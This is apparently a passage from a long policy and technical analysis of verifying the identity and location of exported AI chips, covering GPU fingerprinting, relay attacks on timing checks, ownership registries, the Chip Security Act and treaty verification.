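The experiment used 24 H200s rented through the marketplace vast.ai. The program ran ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. Eight of the ten runs served as the enrolment and the other two as later checks. The closest enrolled fingerprint belonged to the right GPU 98.8% of the time. Using the better match from the two check runs raised this to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval from 98.5% to 100%. In a separate test with 8 GPUs and 16 seeds, different seeds gave clearly different fingerprints.

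This is a good result for a method that needs no new hardware and no machine learning. Tee and Happel say they found the program by trial and error, since Nvidia doesn't publish its chips' internal details. Nobody can therefore say exactly which physical differences the fingerprint measures, or how those differences will change over a chip's life.

### Earlier fingerprints and a map of the chip

The idea of racing for a counter comes from research on privacy. In 2025, Hohentanner, Kemmerzell and Florschütz showed that a web page could fingerprint a visitor's GPU in this way through WebGPU, an interface that lets browsers use the graphics chip. An earlier method, DrawnApart (2022), timed how fast different parts of a GPU did the same small job. In a trial with more than 2,500 volunteers' devices, it lengthened the typical time a website could track a device by up to 67%. A fingerprint that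 is usually right is valuable for tracking web users, but a regulator who might accuse a company of smuggling needs far fewer mistakes. Web users also weren't trying to fake someone else's GPU, as a smuggler might.

GPUs also contain a great deal of SRAM, whose start-up values might serve as a PUF. In 2015, Van Aubel, Bernstein and Niederhagen looked for such patterns in ordinary PC parts and found usable ones in the shared memory of Nvidia GPUs, but not in the registers of the CPUs they tested. This method works only if software can read the memory before anything clears it, and a maker could start clearing it at any time for good security reasons. The pattern is also the same at every start, so an owner who has read it once can send it from anywhere.

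The same objection applies to the "topology certificate" in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026). It is meant for customers who rent a GPU and want to check that the provider hasn't swapped it. A program measures how many clock cycles each multiprocessor needs to fetch data from different regions of memory. The resulting map depends on the chip's layout and internal wiring.

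The map is very steady. During six hours at full load on an RTX 5090, a gaming card, it typically varied by 0.09 cycles, or 0.025% of the average fetch time. The map also shows the type of chip. On an H200, the multiprocessors fall into two groups of 66, and fetching data from the other group's half of the memory system takes 31 cycles longer. A B200 consists of two dies, which show up as two groups of 74.

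The claim that the map identifies individual chips "with 100.0% accuracy" is based on a test that compared an RTX 5090 with an RTX PRO 6000, which are different products with 170 and 188 multiprocessors. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that this doesn't show that two chips of the same model can be told apart, and they cite earlier papers on GPU side channels to support that claim.

They also argue that the map prevents relaying, since a stand-in computer can't reproduce the enrolled chip's map. But in their location tests, the landmarks timed the host computer's network connection, while the GPU measured its map separately. A computer in Tokyo could answer the timed messages and pass on a map from a GPU in Shanghai, or send an old map. A measurement ties the chip to the place only if it starts with a fresh seed and finishes before the timing ends.

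### How much time can the owner gain?

Tee and Happel's protocol does put the measurement inside the timed exchange, which creates a different problem. The landmark has to subtract the time that the program takes, and any error in that figure counts as distance. If the owner runs the program just 1% faster than the landmark expects, this frees

2.9 s × 1% = 29 milliseconds,

and at 100 kilometres per millisecond of round trip in fibre, that hides about 2,900 kilometres.

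Relaying a challenge from Tokyo to Shanghai and back adds at least 17 milliseconds, so the owner of the Tokyo chip would need a speed-up of only 0.6% to hide the delay. They would not need to extract, predict or imitate anything, because the genuine chip would produce the fingerprint in Shanghai. Tee and Happel mention that the owner could gain time by overclocking the chip or rewriting the program to run faster. GPUs also change their own clock speed with temperature and power, often by more than 1%. If the landmark allows for this variation to avoid accusing honest owners, a smuggler may need no speed-up. Changing the clock speed might alter the fingerprint, but nobody has published a test of this.

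A shorter program would help, but to keep the hidden distance under 100 kilometres when the running time is uncertain by 1%, it would have to finish in 100 milliseconds, one twenty-ninth of the time it takes now. The fingerprint would then contain far fewer rounds, and the 98.8% figure would no longer apply. Sending the seed in advance wouldn't solve the problem, because a chip in Shanghai could compute the fingerprint and send it to Tokyo before the timing began.

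### A stored answer for every check

With a fused key, one certificate is enough for any number of challenges. With a fingerprint, the verifier can only check answers it has already measured, and it should use each seed once. One check a day for five years needs 1,825 seeds. At eight enrolment runs per seed, that makes

1,825 × 8 × 2.9 s = 42,340 s,

or about 12 hours for each chip. A factory producing a million chips a year would need more than 1,300 test positions running day and night. Suppose an hour on such a position cost $3. Enrolment would then cost about $35 per chip, which is tolerable. Hourly checks would take 24 times as long, nearly 12 days per chip.

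Using the fingerprints takes little time if the regulator challenges all the GPUs in a training job together. One run occupies a GPU for about three seconds. But a job on 10,000 GPUs usually has to wait if one of them stops, so challenging each GPU once a day, one after another, would delay the job by 29,000 seconds, or about eight hours, every day.

The more serious problem is that the recorded answers must be kept secret, even though the chip itself holds no key to steal. Anyone who steals the list can load it onto a cheap computer, which can then answer every remaining challenge for every chip. SIM-card keys have the same weakness, which public-key certificates avoid. Two governments that don't trust each other also couldn't share a list, since each could use it to impersonate the other's chips, so each would need its own 12 hours with every chip before export.

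### Twenty-four chips and a million

With two check runs, none of the 24 GPUs was mistaken for another. The GPUs form 276 pairs, which aren't quite statistically independent. Even if they were, the result would only show with 95% confidence that at most about 1.1% of pairs are confusable. At that rate, each chip in a population of a million could be confused with about 11,000 others. The true number may well be zero, but 24 GPUs are too few to establish that.

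The test was also easier than the task a regulator would face. It looked for the best match among 24 enrolled GPUs, and every GPU that answered was one of them. In a location check, the verifier knows which chip should be answering and has to decide whether the fingerprint is close enough. Tee and Happel found that runs on the same GPU occasionally differ a lot, so a strict limit will reject some genuine chips, while a looser one would accept less accurate imitations.

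If 1.5% of honest checks failed, the worst rate within the confidence interval, a data centre that checked 100,000 chips once a day would have 1,500 false alarms a day. Repeating each failed check with a new seed would reduce this to about 22 if the failures were independent, but a chip that has drifted since enrolment would fail both times.

### What nobody has tested

Drift is the largest gap in the evidence on ordinary use. Tee and Happel say the effects of transport, power cycles, temperature and the chip's whole working life still need testing. Alpay and Alpay's six-hour run is mildly encouraging, but it measured something else, on one card, at a typical temperature of 62 °C. Years of heavy use shift transistor thresholds by different amounts in different parts of a chip, and no published test shows how that affects either kind of fingerprint. Driver updates could also matter, because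 the driver translates the program into the chip's own instructions, and a new translation might change the timing of the race. If it did, the maker would have to keep an old version of the driver available for years, or every update would make the stored answers useless.

Nobody has published an attempt to imitate the fingerprint either, but the arbiter PUF's history gives some reason to think one could succeed. The order in which multiprocessors reach the counter presumably depends on how long each one's request takes to get there, plus the waiting time that the seed sets. If so, the fingerprint, like an arbiter PUF's response, depends on which sums of fixed delays are smaller, and the owner knows the seed and the program and can run it as often as they like. The steadiness of Alpay and Alpay's maps suggests that an owner could measure at least some of those delays very precisely.

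Imitation might be harder than with an arbiter PUF, because requests queue up and interfere with each other, so the outcome of one round may affect the next. The imitation also has to be ready in 2.9 seconds. But it would only have to come as close to the enrolled fingerprint as the real GPU usually does, and the attacker could run it on a different GPU of the same model, which would already reproduce most of the behaviour.

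### Functions held in reserve

Tee and Happel accept that it may be difficult to prove any one fingerprinting function secure, so they propose developing many. An attacker is unlikely to have broken all of them, and even an attacker who has broken every known function can't rule out that the next challenge will use a new one.

Reserve functions are a real deterrent, but they have drawbacks. The verifier can only use a function that it ran on the chip before the sale, so each one adds to the 12 hours, although a few dozen seeds per function might be enough for surprise checks. Enrolment also has to take place where the future owner can't see the programs. Once a landmark has sent out a function, it is no longer a surprise, and owners can study it on their own chips.

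Reserve functions also protect only against imitation. They don't stop a smuggler from relaying the challenge to the real chip, which can run any of them. If each function takes seconds and its running time is uncertain by half a per cent or more, a relay between Tokyo and Shanghai could go unnoticed. A function that finishes in a tenth of a second and can still distinguish thousands of H200s from one another would therefore be more useful than a large collection of slow ones.

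## What does a verified identity prove about a chip's origin and location?

Suppose the landmark in Osaka sends its challenge and receives a valid signature 9.33 milliseconds later. The regulator wants to conclude that a genuine GPU is in the declared owner's server in Tokyo. That conclusion combines five claims, and the signed response supports some of them much better than others.

| Claim | What the signed answer shows | What else the regulator needs |
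|---|---|---|
| The maker certified this key | The certificate carries the maker's signature | Current revocation data and a count of certificates |
| The key is in this die | Something with access to the key answered | Evidence that owners can't extract the key, or an inspection |
| The die is in this package and server | Nothing | Assembly records and a way to detect swaps |
| The server belongs to this owner | Nothing | Transfer records and checks on the buyer |
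| The server is in this country | A maximum distance from the landmark | More landmarks, or an inspection |

### From the certificate to the die

A valid certificate is only as reliable as the people who controlled the maker's signing key. If the maker published every certificate in an append-only list, outsiders could compare the number of certificates with the number of chips the maker reports selling. A surplus of certificates would need explaining, because it could mean that a factory had certified keys for chips that don't exist.

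No remote check can prove that the key is in the die, because a clone gives the same answers. An inspector on site can get stronger evidence by disconnecting the server from every network and sending the challenge over a cable, which makes a relay to another country much harder. The inspector can then set a calculation that only a GPU of the right class could finish in time, so a cheap computer with a stolen key would fail. The owner might connect the stolen key to another GPU of the same model, but that GPU has its own identity, so the owner would be one GPU short if the inspector tested both identities at once.

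The non-working replicas in the Super Micro case would have failed at the first step, regardless of their stickers. An inspector would not have to test every chip. If 100 of an owner's 10,000 chips are missing, a random sample of about 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip.

Sampling works only if the owner can't prepare for it. Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the draft US law on chip tracking mentions only "periodic" inspections, which need not be random or at short notice. An owner with a few weeks' warning could bring diverted chips back. Chip identities make this harder, because the owner has to bring back the same chips rather than borrow similar ones from another data centre.

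### Joints between dies, boards and servers

An H100's main die sits on an interposer, a piece of silicon that connects it to its memory stacks. The whole package sits on a board in a server with other GPUs, CPUs and network chips. The identity key is in the GPU die, which is a good place for export controls because the die does the restricted work and the key stays with it if someone moves the package to another board.

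The signature identifies only the part that holds the key, which in a B200 package may be just one of the two large dies. Splitting a finished package without ruining it would be very difficult, so a regulator can reasonably treat the package as one object once it has left the factory. Moving packages between boards, or boards between servers, is much easier.

The simplest way to bind a server's parts together is for the maker to record the public key of every part that has one during assembly, then sign the list. At each start, the parts challenge each other, and the server reports any that are missing or new. This catches ordinary swaps, but an attacker who has extracted a part's key can replace that part unnoticed. Chuang and colleagues used a stolen CPU key to pass off a GPU in one computer as part of another, which a list of genuine keys would not have prevented.

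PUF-based proposals make the connection part of the secret. The wires that run between two dies through an interposer differ slightly in resistance and delay from one package to the next, and the copper traces on a circuit board differ in width and therefore in capacitance. A circuit can measure these differences and combine them with the dies' own secrets:

joint key = hash(secret of die A, secret of die B, corrected reading of the connection).

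If someone replaces either die or remakes the connection, the result changes. Like any other PUF reading, this one needs error correction, and solder joints and boards also change as they heat and cool. A joint key that depends on ten parts fails about ten times as often as the secret of one part. If one part in 100,000 lost its secret each year, about one joint key in 10,000 would fail each year.

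Repairs are a bigger problem, because replacing a faulty board also changes the joint key. The chip should therefore keep an identity that doesn't depend on the board and use the joint key only for a second certificate. After a repair, it could still prove that it is the same die, but not that it is on the same board. A technician whom the regulator trusts could then certify the new pairing of die and board. No AI accelerator is publicly known to use a joint key.

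Someone looking for smuggled chips can mostly do without a binding between a GPU and its server, since it matters little which server in Tokyo the GPU is in. The binding matters more to a cloud customer who wants protected hardware, or to an inspector who has sealed a server and later wants to check that its contents haven't changed.

### Who owns the chip?

A chip's verified identity does not prove who bought it. Even Caliptra's owner identity shows only that somebody once burned extra bits into the fuses. The key still works after the buyer sells the server, so it cannot prove who owns the chip now.

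Ownership has to come from a registry, and IAPS's 2024 paper already proposed combining location checks with a central one. An entry could develop like this:

1. The maker enters the chip's public key, model and first buyer.
2. At each sale, the seller and the buyer both sign a transfer that names the public key.
3. The new owner declares a site and connects the chip, which signs a challenge.
4. Landmarks repeat the challenge for as long as the chip is in use.
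5. When the owner retires the chip, an inspector or an approved recycler confirms that it is gone.

The signatures in step 2 show that two companies agreed to a transfer, but not who controls those companies. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* recounts a Bloomberg report on more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, that reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. A registry would have correctly recorded the pharmaceutical company as the buyer. It would have helped only if someone had asked why a drug maker needed so many AI chips, or had noticed that the chips never responded from India.

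Records also become less accurate over time when every owner has to report the next one. CSET therefore recommends that a single entity track where each chip is supposed to be, even if it changes hands several times. That entity could be the chip designer, a trusted third party or the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls.

Even if a chip's recorded owner and address are correct, they don't show who uses it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be serving a US cloud company's regional customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. A stronger chip identity wouldn't distinguish these uses, so a regulator would need the cloud provider's customer records to tell them apart. The article also argues that tracking is infeasible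 at scale because chips sit deep inside layers of infrastructure. This is less convincing, since a chip can sign a challenge however many layers surround it.

### Which country is it in?

The Tokyo example is easy because Japan is surrounded by sea. The Chinese border is roughly 135 km from Hanoi, so a landmark in Hanoi could rule out China only if a local chip answered within about 1.35 milliseconds, including the time to compute the signature. A chip that needs several milliseconds to sign will always fail this test, even if it is in Hanoi. Near a border, the regulator has to rely on inspections or accept that it can't verify the location of some chips.

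For export controls, a regulator only needs to establish that a chip is outside a short list of countries, not which building it is in.

### Relabelled, recycled and counterfeit chips

Smugglers often relabel chips without altering them. Erich Grunewald of IAPS describes the usual route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor legally imports GPUs into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to about 10,000.

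A signed answer would expose the false label as soon as someone powered up the chip, but a customs officer can't easily power up a chip in a sealed crate. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, makers used to send employees to watch a production run and follow the crates to their destination, a practice that is expensive and open to abuse. US authorities have also secretly put tracking devices into shipments they considered risky, according to a Reuters story quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker in the box is no help once someone unpacks the chips, but that is about when an identity check becomes practical, so the two methods complement each other.

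Counterfeits are the easiest case, because a cheaper card with a false label has no certificate for the expensive model. The certificate should name the model because the fuses can be unreliable evidence of it, as Kate's altered mining card showed. If a newer chip had the same weakness, a verifier who read the model from the fuses would accept the altered one, while the factory certificate would still name the original.

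A recycled chip is harder to recognise because its key and certificate are genuine. If someone takes a GPU out of a worn-out server, cleans it and sells it as new, it passes every identity check. The buyer needs the registry to see when the chip first went into use. An SRAM PUF could also hint at earlier use, since its errors tend to increase as the chip ages, but designers who protect a PUF against ageing remove most of that evidence.

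### Chips that go silent

Most smuggled chips will never answer a challenge. A verifier can notice that they are missing only if a registry lists them and sets a deadline, such as requiring each chip to answer a landmark within 60 days of delivery.

Chips also stop responding for reasons other than smuggling. If 2% of a million exported chips stop responding each year because they break, their owners upgrade, or a data centre goes bankrupt, that makes 20,000 cases. A smuggler who diverts 500 chips adds only 2.5% to that total. BIS could not investigate every case, but it could look for patterns, since 500 chips sold to one new buyer that all stop responding in the same week are much more suspicious than 500 scattered failures.

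The owner of a dead chip can hand it over to prove they still have it. But the chip can't sign anything, so the inspector has to identify it by its printed serial number, the same evidence that was defeated with a hair dryer. The factory could record the surface texture of each package beforehand, or the regulator could collect dead chips and count them.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to requiring such checks. In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton and a bipartisan group of eight House members introduced the Chip Security Act, which would make companies verify the location of exported AI chips (Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) covers the House version). By July 2026, the act and two other chip bills were due to go into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, according to *Chips bills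 poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article posted by Senator Banks's office. Tim Scott, the last senator whose approval the sponsors needed, agreed on 3 December, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that it contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips and that the House could vote within days. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), citing Bloomberg, says the bill includes the Chip Security Act. The bill was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

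The most detailed version from the summer is the one that Huizenga (2026) offered in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. The final wording may differ. Under the June text, the Commerce Department would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for data-centre AI chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. Commerce could accept any of these:

- periodic inspections or inventories at the approved site
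- regular statements from a US-headquartered or otherwise reliable company that all its chips are accounted for
- pings from a trusted landmark, using secure software or firmware
- other methods that give significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

Only the third clearly depends on a hardware identity. Commerce could set different rules for different regions and companies. For example, it might require only signed statements from a large US cloud provider but require an unknown distributor to answer pings.

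The text would also let Commerce keep a record of each chip's location and current end user, and require companies to supply that information. The final rule could require a report whenever a mechanism still can't confirm, after a reasonable time for repairs, that a chip is in a permitted location. Together, these provisions would create a registry and a response to failed location checks, which a key alone can't provide.

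The June text doesn't direct Commerce to require hardware changes for location checks, so the first checks would use the keys that chips already have, including the fused keys in Nvidia's GPUs. This makes the law quicker to apply, since a major change to a chip's design typically takes two to three years. It also means the checks would rely on whatever resistance to extraction those keys already have, and nobody would have to show that an owner can't extract the keys.

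Commerce would have two years to complete its first assessment of possible improvements, which must estimate the cost of defeating the mechanisms at scale. It could then take up to two more years to require something stronger. If the bill became law in December 2026, the stronger requirement might not come until the end of 2030, and several more generations of chips would be in use by then.

### "New, untested, and potentially infeasible"

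The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, used these words about the tracking mandates in March 2026. In a July 2025 letter, it and other trade groups called the requirements burdensome and asked for a full feasibility review first.

Nvidia may have been more optimistic in private. Bill Foster, a Democratic representative from Illinois and a cosponsor of the act, told MIT Technology Review in an interview published on 12 November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had said the company could implement it. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) gives Foster's account of their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster said they never put anything in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

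This is one politician's memory of a conversation about a bill he supports, but other evidence supports it. The CAIS Action Fund, which lobbies for the act, quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop", and notes that prototypes already run on H100s. In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, an opt-in tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country chips are in, but would not discuss whether it could prevent smuggling.

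Optional location checks probably couldn't expose smuggling by themselves, because a smuggler would leave them switched off. But if most honest customers used them, regulators would have fewer unexplained chips to investigate. Asked about smuggling in October 2026, Nvidia replied that governments and media had found "insignificant diversion" of controlled products compared with the computing power China already has. A registry with location checks would be one way to test that claim.

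The two sides partly mean different things by "feasible". A prototype on an H100 shows that a chip can answer a ping when its owner isn't cheating, so the industry's objection looks weak on that point. The prototype does not show how many false alarms a million chips would produce or whether a determined owner could cheat, so "untested" is a fair description there. The CAIS Action Fund replies that the trade groups have set an impossible condition, since they want proof at global scale before anyone may deploy the system at that scale. To get around this, CSET suggests letting each company choose its own method at first. After a trial period, BIS could mandate whichever worked best or keep the choice open.

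Cost is unlikely to be the deciding factor. Transformer cites IAPS estimates of less than $1 million for the firmware update, plus about $25,000 a year for each of 100 to 500 landmark servers. The servers would therefore cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, or $2.50 to $12.50 per chip annually for a million chips. Following up leads would cost extra, and CSET calls the overall cost feasible but "non-trivial".

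Supporters of a ping-based system want it to provide leads for an agency that has few inspectors and to make smuggling more expensive, though they don't expect it to catch every smuggler. CSET's report of September 2026 also concludes that such a system would achieve both aims. The report compared methods by verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and found pings more robust than video inspections, mail-in inspections and inventory software. But it does not endorse a mandate without reservation, because of the system's shortcomings.

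### Surveillance and trust abroad

Foreign customers have reason to be uneasy about a US government record of where every AI chip is and who uses it. Although a ping doesn't reveal a chip's exact position or the data it is processing, a landmark operator who sees a permanent identity every day learns how many chips a company has, when it installs them and when it switches them off. That is useful intelligence about a foreign government's data centres, and anyone who broke into the registry would have it too. CSET proposes having a certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest, which might reassure customers in Japan but not those in China.

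*US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (Bloomberg, 2025) reported that Beijing summoned Nvidia's representatives in late July 2025 over US plans for location tracking and other alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia replied that its chips contain no kill switches or backdoors. A year later, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's objections to the three bills in the defence package.

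A location check requires neither a kill switch nor a backdoor, and Huizenga's text states that it does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch. But a buyer can't easily confirm what a chip's firmware does, and the policy may not last. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill next year that would require a chip to have a valid licence before it could connect. A foreign buyer could reasonably conclude from this that today's tracking is a first step towards remote control.

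CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether such measures will preserve global trust in US technology. The worry is that customers will buy fewer tracked US chips and turn to Huawei or other suppliers. Transformer reported in 2025 that Chinese alternatives were still far behind in quality and scale, so most buyers had little choice. In case that changes, the June text would require Commerce to assess foreign competitors every year and allow it to waive the requirements if they put US companies at too great a disadvantage.

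### Deterring smugglers and verifying a treaty

An identity can be good enough for export controls even if some owners manage to cheat. Let G be a smuggler's profit on a chip that nobody catches, L the loss if someone does, and p the probability of being caught. Smuggling stops paying when

p × L > (1 − p) × G, or p > G / (G + L).

Suppose the profit is $10,000, and a smuggler who is caught loses a $20,000 chip and pays a $60,000 fine. Smuggling then loses money on average if p, the chance of being caught, exceeds 10,000 / 90,000, or about 11%. A location system that misses most smuggled chips could therefore still make smuggling unprofitable, as long as smugglers can't tell in advance which chips it will miss.

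Under a treaty in which two states agree to limit their AI computing power, a government might value hidden chips at ten times what it would lose by being caught, and p would then have to be at least 91%. Nobody has publicly tested the existing fused keys against an intelligence agency's laboratory, so they would be a poor basis for that much confidence.

The two states would also disagree about whose certificates to trust. The US can accept Nvidia's, but China would have little reason to, and the US would have as little reason to accept Huawei's. Each side would need its own record of the other's public keys, and would probably have to watch the chips being installed in tamper-evident enclosures. Inspections would have to be random and at short notice, as Rehman says of nuclear inspections. The two sides could at least share a list of public keys safely, unlike a list of behavioural fingerprints.

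Even a perfect identity can only show that declared chips exist and are where they should be. A state could still cheat by building a second data centre with undeclared chips, and detecting those is the hardest part of such a treaty. Inspectors would need production records from the foundries and other evidence, such as a site's electricity use. China makes its own AI chips, so some of those records would have to come from Chinese factories.
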